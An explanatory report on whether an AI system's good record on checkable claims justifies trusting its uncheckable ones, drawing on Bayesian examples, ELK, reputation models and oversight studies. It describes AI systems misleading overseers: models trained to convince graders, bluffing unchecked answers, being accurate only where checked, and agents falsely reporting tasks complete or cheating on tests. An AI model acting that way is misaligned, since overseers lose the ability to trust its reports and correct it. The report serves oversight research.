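# Whether trust earned on checkable claims spreads to uncheckable ones in AI oversight

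## Checkable claims, uncheckable claims and the overseer's trust

AI oversight means judging an AI system's output, either to decide whether people should use it or to train the system further. The overseer is the person or AI model that decides whether to accept the system's claims. Overseers can usually check only some of those claims. They must judge the rest on indirect evidence, such as how well the system did on the claims they could check. Relying on that record is often reasonable, but it can lead an overseer to trust the uncheckable claims more than the evidence warrants.

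Suppose an AI system has written a research report on whether a common heart drug slows memory loss. The overseer, a health official with some training in statistics, has one afternoon to review its twenty claims. The official can check twelve by rerunning the analysis on the attached patient data and looking up the cited papers, and all twelve are right. The official must also decide by evening what to do about the other eight. Two of these predict the results of a trial that ends next year. Four rest on a genetic method that the official does not know well enough to judge. The last two describe what the drug does inside the brain cells of living patients, in more detail than any current method can observe.

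*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that works on a dataset and a research goal for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper. Expert scientists tested 102 statements from three of these reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. They confirmed 85.5% of the statements about data analysis and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. An overseer who could rerun the code and look up the papers but could not judge the interpretations, and who assumed that all the statements were equally accurate, would have overestimated the accuracy of the interpretations by about 25 percentage points. That gap is large, though three reports are a small sample.

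### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is checkable if the overseer can determine whether it is true before the decision is due, using the time, skill and tools at hand. Otherwise it is uncheckable, even if someone else could check it or the same overseer could do so later. Checkability therefore depends on the overseer's circumstances as well as the claim, and changing the time allowed can be enough to alter it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about short stories that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the text, but that every reader with unlimited time got right. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, made similar questions hard by allowing five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

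Claims can also be partly checkable. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. Checking the whole schedule may take more attention than the organizer has, but comparing two entries is easy. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/J. With fifty requirements, that minimum is 2%, so passing one check is weak evidence of a conflict-free schedule, though the evidence adds up over many checks.

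The official cannot check eight of the claims, for different reasons. The official will eventually learn whether the two predictions about the trial were right, which helps in judging the next report but not this one. A geneticist could settle the four claims about the genetic method, though the right expert may have to be a narrow specialist. In a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman described science questions that a specialist in the right subfield can answer, but that scientists from other fields mostly get wrong even after half an hour or more of searching the web. Expert checking can also require a research project. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced in radiation biology, in one case by comparing a proposed set of 12 genes with thousands of random sets of the same size. One hypothesis held up, one failed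 and one stayed ambiguous.

An experimenter can mark an overseer's verdict right or wrong only if someone knows the answer, and nobody can now settle the two claims about living brain cells. Evidence about how often overseers accept false claims therefore comes almost entirely from claims that the participants couldn't check but the experimenter could. Applying that evidence to claims nobody can check is an extrapolation.

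### Goldman's argument from track records

Philosophers studied this problem before AI researchers did. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Goldman assumes that limits of time, cost or ability keep the novice from becoming an expert before deciding. He calls an expert's statements *esoteric* if they belong to the field of expertise and the novice has no way of knowing personally whether they are true. The novice does not understand some of these statements, and understands others but cannot assess them. *Exoteric* statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to find out whether they are true.

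Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence, but a track record consists of answers to a field's questions, and a novice by definition cannot mark those answers. His solution is that a statement is esoteric only relative to a position, and positions change. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. If someone repeatedly makes statements that are esoteric at the time and turn out true once anyone can check, novices can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, even if they don't understand what it is. Similarly, a car owner who could never have named the fault can see that the car runs after a repair. Luck is a poor explanation for repeated success when there are thousands of possible answers, as there are for a doctor choosing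 a medicine.

Goldman acknowledged that the argument has limits. Novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record, and a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look one up. The record also establishes expertise only in a certain domain.

The health official's evidence is weaker than Goldman's in one way. The official could check the twelve claims that day, so getting them right shows that the system can run an analysis and report a paper correctly. It does not yet show that the system has a way of knowing things that the official lacks. If the predictions about the trial come true, the official will have the kind of record Goldman had in mind. How far the twelve correct claims support the other eight depends partly on whether the same skill produced both groups and whether the system could tell which claims the official would check.

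### Trust transfer, leak and how to measure them

A source's *record* is the share of its checked claims that overseers found correct, here twelve out of twelve. *Trust transfer* is how much the source's record on other claims changes an overseer's belief in one claim. If the official would have given a genetic claim a 60% chance of being true before the checks and gives it 85% afterwards, 25 points of trust have transferred. *Leak* is the part of this transfer that the evidence does not justify. If twelve correct claims of another kind justify a rise only to 70%, the leak is 15 points.

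Experiments seldom observe belief directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of studies of AI-assisted decisions, separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for counting how often people accept the system's advice.

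An ideal experiment on leak would assign overseers at random to see a strong record or a weak one. Everyone would then judge the same uncheckable claims, some of which the experimenter knows to be false. The measure is:

*leak = acceptance rate of false uncheckable claims after a strong record − acceptance rate of false uncheckable claims after a weak record*

An overseer who cannot tell true claims from false ones, and who has good reason to trust the source more, will accept more of both. Part of the difference between the groups could therefore be due to sound inference with unlucky results. The experimenter can address this by telling both groups how often the system is right on uncheckable claims. Its record on other claims then adds little information, and any remaining difference between the groups is leak.

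Some studies can detect transfer but not leak. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) showed language models the accuracy records of fictional informants, then had them weigh natural and spiritual explanations of the same event. The task doesn't treat either explanation as correct, so the study can measure how far a record's influence extends but not whether a model accepted something false.

Studies should also report how often the overseer accepts true claims, because an overseer can bring leak to zero by rejecting everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that this policy would also catch every error. Similarly, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that a test of people who check AI work rewards suspicion if it scores only the errors they catch.

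A single accuracy figure does not solve the problem, as some invented numbers show.

| | After a weak record | After a strong record |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted | 40% | 60% |
| True claims accepted | 60% | 78% |
| Verdicts correct, if half the claims are true | 60% | 59% |
| Verdicts correct, if nine in ten are true | 60% | 74% |

The leak is 20 points in both cases, but overall accuracy barely changes in one and improves considerably in the other, because accepting more claims raises accuracy when most claims are true.

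Signal detection theory, the standard statistical treatment of such judgments, measures an overseer's ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from their willingness to call a claim false. Let H be the share of false claims the overseer rejects and F the share of true claims the overseer rejects, and let z convert a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. In the table, d′ stays at about 0.5 while c rises from 0 to about 0.5, which means the overseers have become more willing to accept claims but no better at telling true ones from false ones.

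In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the separate assessment from each source. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, but seeing them agree made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. The study tested the effect of agreement rather than a past record, but its design is a good model for studying whether trust spreads from checkable claims to uncheckable ones, because it makes the cue uninformative and counts acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

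Wrongly rejecting good work can be as hard to detect as wrongly accepting flawed work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers missed 1.4% of flawed work when they had no trace of how the work was done, and none when they had a detailed one. But with the trace, their false alarms on good work rose from 39% to 60%. If half the work is flawed, the trace is worth having only when a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. To limit both kinds of error, Zhang and colleagues set a ceiling on the chance that a review accepts a false claim and a floor on the chance that it accepts a true one. Adding checks to meet the first target makes the second harder to meet, because each check gives a true claim another chance to fail.

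### Automation bias and three test procedures

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion*. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of it. Unlike leak, automation bias doesn't require a track record, since a person may defer to a machine the first time they use it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that even trained judges may assume a model is competent across many fields because they think no one would pay them to evaluate it otherwise.

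In *consultancy*, one adviser argues to a judge for one answer. Experimenters usually make the assigned answer correct half the time, so a judge who always defers does no better than chance. In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always defers is right as often as the adviser's choices are.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who decides between them. Its proponents hypothesize that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a judge could identify the correct answer without being able to check it alone.

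*Sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021, is a way of testing oversight methods. Non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are at some task but worse than experts. Bowman and colleagues explain that the experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result, so the non-experts work with claims they cannot check and the researchers still learn which verdicts were wrong.

### When verdicts also train the model

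If the health official wrongly accepts a claim about genetics, the harm comes from what the ministry does next, but if the official's verdict is also used to train the AI, it affects every later report too. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) defines scalable oversight as the problem of accurately supervising the training of increasingly powerful models, whose outputs people may no longer be able to verify efficiently. Its example is a language model that learns to search hundreds of pages of records and work out which laws a company has broken.

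In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards those rated highly. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this trains the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Leak would make this worse, because if twelve correct claims are enough to get the whole report accepted, training rewards accuracy on those twelve but not on the other eight.

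In the debate training that Bowman described, the reward depends on the judge's confidence, so small shifts in belief matter even when they don't change the verdict. A judge who is 75% sure of an answer gives a small reward to the debater who defended it and a small penalty to the opponent. The plan was to train judges extensively in fields where someone can check the answers, then have them judge uncheckable questions in much harder and stranger fields. Bowman called it "a big open question" whether that works.

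## When a good record on checked claims is evidence about unchecked ones

A record on checked claims is evidence about unchecked ones only because it is evidence about the source. By rerunning the statistics, the health official may learn that the system is competent, and a competent system is more likely to be right about genetics too, even though the rerun shows nothing about the genetic method itself. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how strong this evidence is. To use it, the overseer lists the kinds of source the system might be, estimates how likely each is, and works out how likely each would be to produce the record.

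### Three types of source

Suppose the overseer thinks the system belongs to one of three types.

| Type of source | Probability before any check | Accuracy on checkable claims | Accuracy on uncheckable claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reliable everywhere | 0.5 | 95% | 95% |
| B: mediocre everywhere | 0.3 | 60% | 60% |
| C: reliable only where the overseer can check | 0.2 | 95% | 50% |

The numbers are invented, and another overseer could reasonably choose different ones. A type C system need not be dishonest. The arithmetic is the same whether the uncheckable claims are harder or the system is careless or deceptive wherever nobody can catch it.

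Before any check, the expected accuracy on an uncheckable claim is the average of the three accuracies, weighted by probability:

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.755

The overseer then checks 20 claims and finds them all correct. If each claim is right or wrong independently of the others, a type A source has a 0.95²⁰ chance of getting all 20 right, or about 36%. Type C has the same chance because it is just as accurate on checkable claims. For type B the chance is 0.60²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. Multiplying each type's starting probability by its chance gives 0.179 for A, 0.00001 for B and 0.072 for C. Dividing each result by their total gives updated probabilities of 0.714 for A, almost zero for B and 0.286 for C. The expected accuracy on an uncheckable claim is now 0.821.

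| Correct checks in a row | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected accuracy, next checkable claim | Expected accuracy, uncheckable claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.845 | 0.755 |
| 1 | 0.562 | 0.213 | 0.225 | 0.875 | 0.774 |
| 5 | 0.685 | 0.041 | 0.274 | 0.936 | 0.812 |
| 20 | 0.714 | 0.000 | 0.286 | 0.950 | 0.821 |
| 100 | 0.714 | 0.000 | 0.286 | 0.950 | 0.821 |

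Most of the gain comes from the first five checks, which nearly rule out type B. After twenty, further checks add nothing. Types A and C make mistakes on checkable claims equally often, so no record on those claims, good or bad, can shift the odds between them from 5 to 2. The good record also raises the probability of type C from 20% to 29%, because the probability that B loses is divided between A and C.

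An overseer might also start at 75.5% but treat the checks as a measure of the source's accuracy on all claims. After 20 correct checks, this overseer expects about 95% of uncheckable claims to be right. The record justifies only 6.6 of that 19.5 percentage point rise, and the other 12.9 points are leak.

The overseer needs evidence on which types A and C would differ, and can get some from the report's two predictions about the trial once the results are in. After 20 correct checks, the official's expected accuracy for the remaining uncheckable claims is 0.82. It rises to 0.87 if one prediction comes true and to 0.91 if both do. If the first one fails, it drops to 0.59, well below its value before any checks. A single resolved prediction can therefore matter more than any number of further checks on the data analysis. This holds only if a type C source would be as inaccurate about the trial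 as about other uncheckable claims. It fails for a system that is careful whenever its errors might eventually be discovered, because that system would be careful about the trial too.

### What a sample of checks can prove

Statisticians can bound an error rate without guessing at types of source. If a source errs at rate q, the chance that k randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − q)ᵏ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

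*q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)*, or roughly *3/k*

Sixty checks with no errors give an upper bound of 4.9% on the true error rate. If the rate were any higher, sixty checks would find no errors less than one time in twenty. Twenty checks with no errors give a weaker bound of 14%, and the official's twelve would give 22%.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses this bound to work out when a worker can stop checking an AI system's drafts. In one example, a defect takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but wastes ten hours if it slips through. Checking then saves time unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To establish at 95% confidence that the defect rate is that low, the worker needs 352 audited drafts in a row without a defect. Lijo adds that the drafts must all be for the same kind of task.

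That condition matters most here because the bound covers only the pool from which the overseer drew the sample. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims and the overseer can check 600 of them. The overseer checks 60 of the 600 at random and finds no errors. The error rate among the 600 is then probably below 5%, but the other 400 claims could all be false, so the overseer can conclude only that the error rate across all 1,000 is probably below about 43%. Checking all 600 and finding no errors would lower that figure only to 40%. The official picked the twelve claims because they were checkable, so they are not a random sample of the report.

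To draw conclusions about the 400 from the 600, the overseer needs an assumption that connects them, such as the probabilities assigned to types A and C, and that assumption cannot come from the sample.

### Two reporters that agree on every question people can check

The same ambiguity can arise when developers train an AI system to answer questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery and sensors, including a camera. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences look good because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly then, the predictor must somehow account for the fake or the tampering. The developers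 therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weaker AI runs the vault, any tampering is plain to see, and people can label every answer correctly. The developers then hope the reporter will also answer honestly in cases that people cannot follow.

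Two different reporters would get every training question right. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. A table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows when their answers differ. Both answer yes if the diamond is in place, but if it is gone and the camera still shows it, the human simulator answers yes and the direct translator answers no.

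The direct translator corresponds to type A in the three-type example, and the human simulator corresponds to type C. But type C's errors fall at random among the uncheckable claims, while the human simulator's errors fall exactly where people would be fooled. An overseer who screens the human simulator's answers by how plausible they seem will therefore catch none of its errors.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the training data can't settle whether training would produce an honest reporter or the human simulator, because both have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. But mistakes by the people who label the data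 would favor the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes and so scores better.

The human simulator is also just one of many reporters that would pass. A forum post, *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, points out that a reporter could learn to reason for itself in various other ways and still answer all the training questions. The probability an overseer assigns to type C has to cover all of these reporters.

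*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a theorem. Its example is an AI trained to predict whether pieces of code are correct, with labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training set. The AI might learn to predict whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem applies to training that doesn't favor one agent over another when both are fully capable on the training cases. If the evaluator is perfect on those cases but would err on some others, such training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the agent can learn, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

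The first result rules out certainty but doesn't give a probability. Real training procedures tend to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, and they might tend to produce honest ones. Christiano and colleagues discuss ways to strengthen any such tendency, and others have since proposed more. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's review was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because an honest reporter distinguishes between situations that look the same to a person. The review's counterexample is a reporter that earns the reward by randomizing its answers.

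The theorem also applies only to feedback on what the agent does. Evidence from inside the system could in principle distinguish two reporters that give the same answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes language models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple statistical probes of the models' internal activations could usually recover the correct answer when the model gave a wrong one. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the errors themselves and knew the right answers.

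### Speakers who want the overseer to say yes

The three-type example and the vault both work even if the source doesn't care whether anyone believes it. Economists have studied advisers who do care. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can show reliability only by acting reliably, and so benefits from building a reputation by providing accurate and valuable information. In some situations, the adviser then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

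In Sobel's model, as Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness*, a friendly adviser always tells the truth. An adviser whose interests are opposed to the decision maker's sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study the management of secret intelligence sources, note that in models of this kind an adviser typically builds trust before exploiting it.

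A simplified case with two decisions shows why. Suppose a hostile adviser gains whatever the decision maker loses, and the decision maker follows the advice until they catch a lie. An adviser who lies at once wins the first stake and nothing more. An adviser who tells the truth first loses the first stake and then wins the second. Waiting to lie is better for the adviser whenever the second stake is more than twice the first. If every hostile adviser therefore tells the truth at first, early truthfulness is no evidence of friendliness, for the same reason that correct checks cannot separate type A from type C.

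Morris's own model can be used to calculate what a reputation is worth. The decision maker starts out thinking that each of two states of the world is equally likely. A good adviser reports a signal that is right with probability γ, while a bad one always recommends the same action, whatever the signal. If the decision maker thinks the adviser is good with probability λ, then in the last round that recommendation raises belief in the matching state from 0.5 to

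*(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)*

If the signal is right 95% of the time, the result is 0.65 when λ is 0.5 and 0.87 when λ is 0.9. The better reputation more than doubles the effect of the same false advice.

Rising stakes can also lead a party with hidden motives to behave well for a while. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the person receiving advice has the hidden bias and must behave well to keep getting accurate information. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and then grow, which gives the biased receiver a reason to behave well early on. An overseer who moves from minor tasks to important ones should likewise expect good behaviour at first from a source that plans to exploit its record later.

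These models differ from the health official's situation. Morris's decision maker learns the true state after each decision, so an adviser who uses a good reputation to pass off bad advice eventually damages that reputation. If nobody ever finds out whether a certain kind of claim is true, a source can deceive on those claims indefinitely and keep a perfect record on the rest.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study the problem from the checker's side. In one of their examples, a worker tells an employer about two previous jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one former boss. Suppose the employer wants to hire the worker only if both jobs went well. Every worker wants to be hired and will claim whatever helps. The employer can always catch a worker who did badly in both jobs, but not every worker who did badly in one. The table gives the probability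 of a wrong decision under four rules.

| Employer's rule | Worker good in both jobs | Worker good only in the first | Worker good only in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always check the first job | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Check one job at random | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Let the worker choose the job to check | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No rule can bring the sum of a row below one, a result that Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. A worker who was good in only one of the two jobs can tell the same story as one who was good in both, and will pass whenever the employer checks that job. To avoid ever accepting such a worker, the employer would also have to reject the one who was good in both.

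Letting the worker choose what to show is the worst rule in the table, but it can be the best if the employer wants something different. Suppose each job has a score between 0 and 1, all combinations of scores are equally likely, and the employer wants the two scores to add up to at least 1. The best rule is then to ask the worker to prove a score of at least two thirds in whichever job the worker chooses. This rule leads to a wrong decision one time in six, compared with one in four for random checking.

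In any such problem with two facts, the best rule errs at most a third of the time. If a share δ of requests should be accepted, rejecting everyone errs with probability δ. Checking one fact at random errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, because a speaker with a bad case is accepted at most half the time. The smaller of these two probabilities is never above one third.

That guarantee depends on being able to check either fact. An official who can check the statistics but not the genetics is like an employer who can call only the first boss. If everyone did well in the first job and half did badly in the second, the call is useless, and the employer will be wrong half the time whether they hire everyone or no one. Calling one of the two bosses at random would reduce that to a quarter of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener also cannot punish a false claim, so their limits do not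 apply to schemes that add penalties.

### How much transfer is right

An overseer who ignores the record to avoid leak also makes a mistake. In the three-type example, this overseer's confidence stays at 0.755 after 20 correct checks, when the evidence supports 0.821. If a decision requires 80% confidence, the overseer rejects claims that should pass.

In the example, the 20 checks raised expected accuracy on checkable claims by 10.5 percentage points, from 0.845 to 0.95, and on uncheckable claims by 6.6 points. Each point gained on checkable claims therefore justifies a gain of about 0.63 of a point on uncheckable ones. That ratio depends on the odds of type A versus type C.

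| Odds of A to C | Expected accuracy on uncheckable claims after many correct checks | Points justified per point gained on checkable claims |
|---|---|---|
| No type C | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 5 to 2 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 1 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 2 to 7 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

If type C is more than three and a half times as likely as type A, a good record should lower the overseer's trust in uncheckable claims. The record rules out type B, which is right 60% of the time on all claims, and leaves mostly type C, which is right half the time on uncheckable ones.

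Shared skill is one reason to favour type A. If the system reached its genetic conclusions with the same code and data that the official has just verified, any error in those conclusions would have to come from the steps that differ. The fewer steps that differ, the less likely a type C source is. The argument is weaker for the claims about living brain cells, which depend little on skill at running a regression.

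A good record on checked claims can also be evidence about unchecked ones if the same honesty lies behind both. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones. Rewarding true answers to checkable questions then rewards honesty on those questions. If the system has learned to be honest, it will also be honest on questions nobody can check, and when unsure, it can at least give its best guess. The impossibility theorem means only that correct answers in training cannot guarantee honesty on uncheckable questions.

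Morris similarly weighs the benefits and harms of learning from an adviser's past advice. It gives a bad adviser a reason to advise honestly, and it helps the decision maker tell good advisers from bad. But it can also lead a good adviser to withhold true advice that sounds like what a bad adviser would say, and if the good adviser cares enough about reputation, the decision maker learns nothing from the advice. Any of these effects can outweigh the others, depending on the model's parameters.

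The probability of type C depends on facts about the system that an overseer cannot learn from its record on checkable claims. The lower accuracy of the interpretations in the Kosmos reports is a reason not to set this probability near zero. The probability should be higher if the system can tell which claims the overseer will check, or if its training rewarded only answers that people could verify.

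## Whether AI systems are as reliable where nobody can check

Trust transfer does harm only if a system is less reliable on the claims an overseer can't check. Type C in the three-type example was less reliable on those claims, and no record on checkable claims could reveal it. Evidence about real systems has to come from people who can check more than the usual overseer, such as specialists, researchers who can read the system's files, and experimenters who built the task and know the answer. They have found many errors that an ordinary reader would miss, and large differences between models.

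A gap in reliability between checkable and uncheckable claims can come from uneven ability, or from training that rewards what graders can check or what convinces them. Uneven ability produces errors wherever the work is hard for the system, whether or not anyone checks it, while training on such rewards tends to produce errors where graders don't look.

### Uneven ability

Work that people can easily check often requires different skills from work they can't. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to pursue the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents' recurring faults included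 poor judgment about what is worth publishing and a failure to back out of dead ends. Most programmers could confirm that the code ran, but recognizing that the research had failed took people who had worked on the same questions.

AI models can score high on standard tests and still fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

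A gap like this can arise without dishonesty, and an overseer who knows about it can allow for it. For example, experts found that interpretations in the Kosmos reports were right much less often than data analyses, so a reader can give the interpretations less weight.

### Rewards for what a grader can check

Developers train many models on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding. If the program can't check part of an answer, developers can leave that part out of the reward, so the model gets no training on it, or reward it unchecked, so the model may learn to write something convincing whether or not it is correct.

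Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the bluffing. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short program and says whether it is buggy or correct. It can prove "buggy" by giving an input on which the program fails. No test can prove "correct", because tests can reveal bugs but can't rule them out. The reward pays *r* for a counterexample that works and *b* for the answer "correct", which it doesn't check. On a buggy program, answering "correct" therefore always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *r* only when the counterexample works, which happens with probability *p*. To a first approximation, honesty should survive training if

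*p × r > b*

If a model finds a working counterexample 70% of the time and gets a reward of 1 when it does, its average reward is 0.7. It therefore does better by bluffing whenever the reward for an unchecked answer is more than 0.7.

The rule held up fairly well in seven set-ups, which used small models on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty counted as collapsed when the model gave an honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items. No run above the threshold ended in collapse. Well below it, honesty did collapse, in some runs to 3% or less. Just below it, the result depended on the grader. Bottman and Oblomkov compared a grader that checked the model's proofs with one that rewarded them at random, at the same average rate as at the start of training. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, the model stayed honest in five of the runs with checked proofs and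 in none of the runs with random rewards. The real check rewarded only proofs that worked, so the model got better at producing them, and sometimes honest attempts began to earn more reward than bluffs before the model had stopped making honest attempts.

This is a controlled comparison of the same model with and without a reliable grader, though the models are far smaller than the leading ones. It also shows that models can bluff even when they contain the relevant information. In ten models that had collapsed on the logic puzzles, a simple statistical probe of the internal activations, fitted before training, still separated true cases from false ones almost as well as in honest models, even though the models' answers no longer reflected the difference.

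In the logic puzzles, a model can prove either answer, so rewards can be given for proofs alone. With this rule, the models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. This doesn't work for code because a model can't prove that a program is correct in this task. Making the reward for counterexamples much larger doesn't solve the problem either. When *p × r* was three times *b*, both code models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

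### Rewards for what convinces a grader

When people grade a model's work by judgment, training rewards the model for getting their approval. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the errors left after such training will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model's reports contain 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80. Training that removes exactly those 80 makes the model much more accurate, but reviewers will catch none of the remaining 20, so its record will look spotless. An overseer who still assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors will greatly overestimate how strong this evidence is.

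In the best-known experiment on this effect, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but automatic graders replaced people during training. The story graders were models fitted to human judgments. The program grader ran only the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests.

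Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge the answer to each story question and ten to judge each program. They approved programs written after training 14.3 percentage points more often than those written before, although the later programs were hardly more often correct. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one grader and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. The trained models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators devised.

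Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR machine learning conference's blog track. They found that the training had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases, and that the automatic graders were given none of the story. Training could therefore reward little besides persuasive argument. When they restored the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

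Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. But when they gave the newer model the same shortened stories, its accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell still did not return. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people.

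### False reports of finished work

More recent evidence comes from agents that carry out long tasks and report on them. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes agents that stop early, claim to have finished and play down problems, mostly on large tasks or ones that a program can't easily check. Greenblatt suspects that, on hard-to-check tasks, training rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and not mentioning that they had skipped them. When asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they hadn't. These are one heavy user's impressions, mostly of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on unusually difficult work, and Greenblatt expected the problem to shrink within a year.

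Measurements of newer models suggest that it persists. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often left requested work incomplete and commonly gave misleading reports. It points to an incentive to overclaim, since harder tasks take more effort to finish but no more effort to claim as finished. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

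Agents also treat a partial check as proof that the whole task succeeded, much as an overseer might. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false claims in agents' work reports by type. In 235 of them, or 69.3%, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, and in 56 of those it inferred a further result from a completed step or a limited check. One agent passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong branch. The requested change never arrived, and rerunning the tests would not have revealed the problem.

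*K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, recorded overclaiming in 6.4% to 68.2% of assessments, depending on the model. One GPT-5.6 model overclaimed in 9.7% of assessments and Claude Opus 5 in 32.6%, although their overall quality scores were almost equal. An overseer therefore can't infer from a model's overall quality score that it reports honestly.

### Two tests of AI-written research

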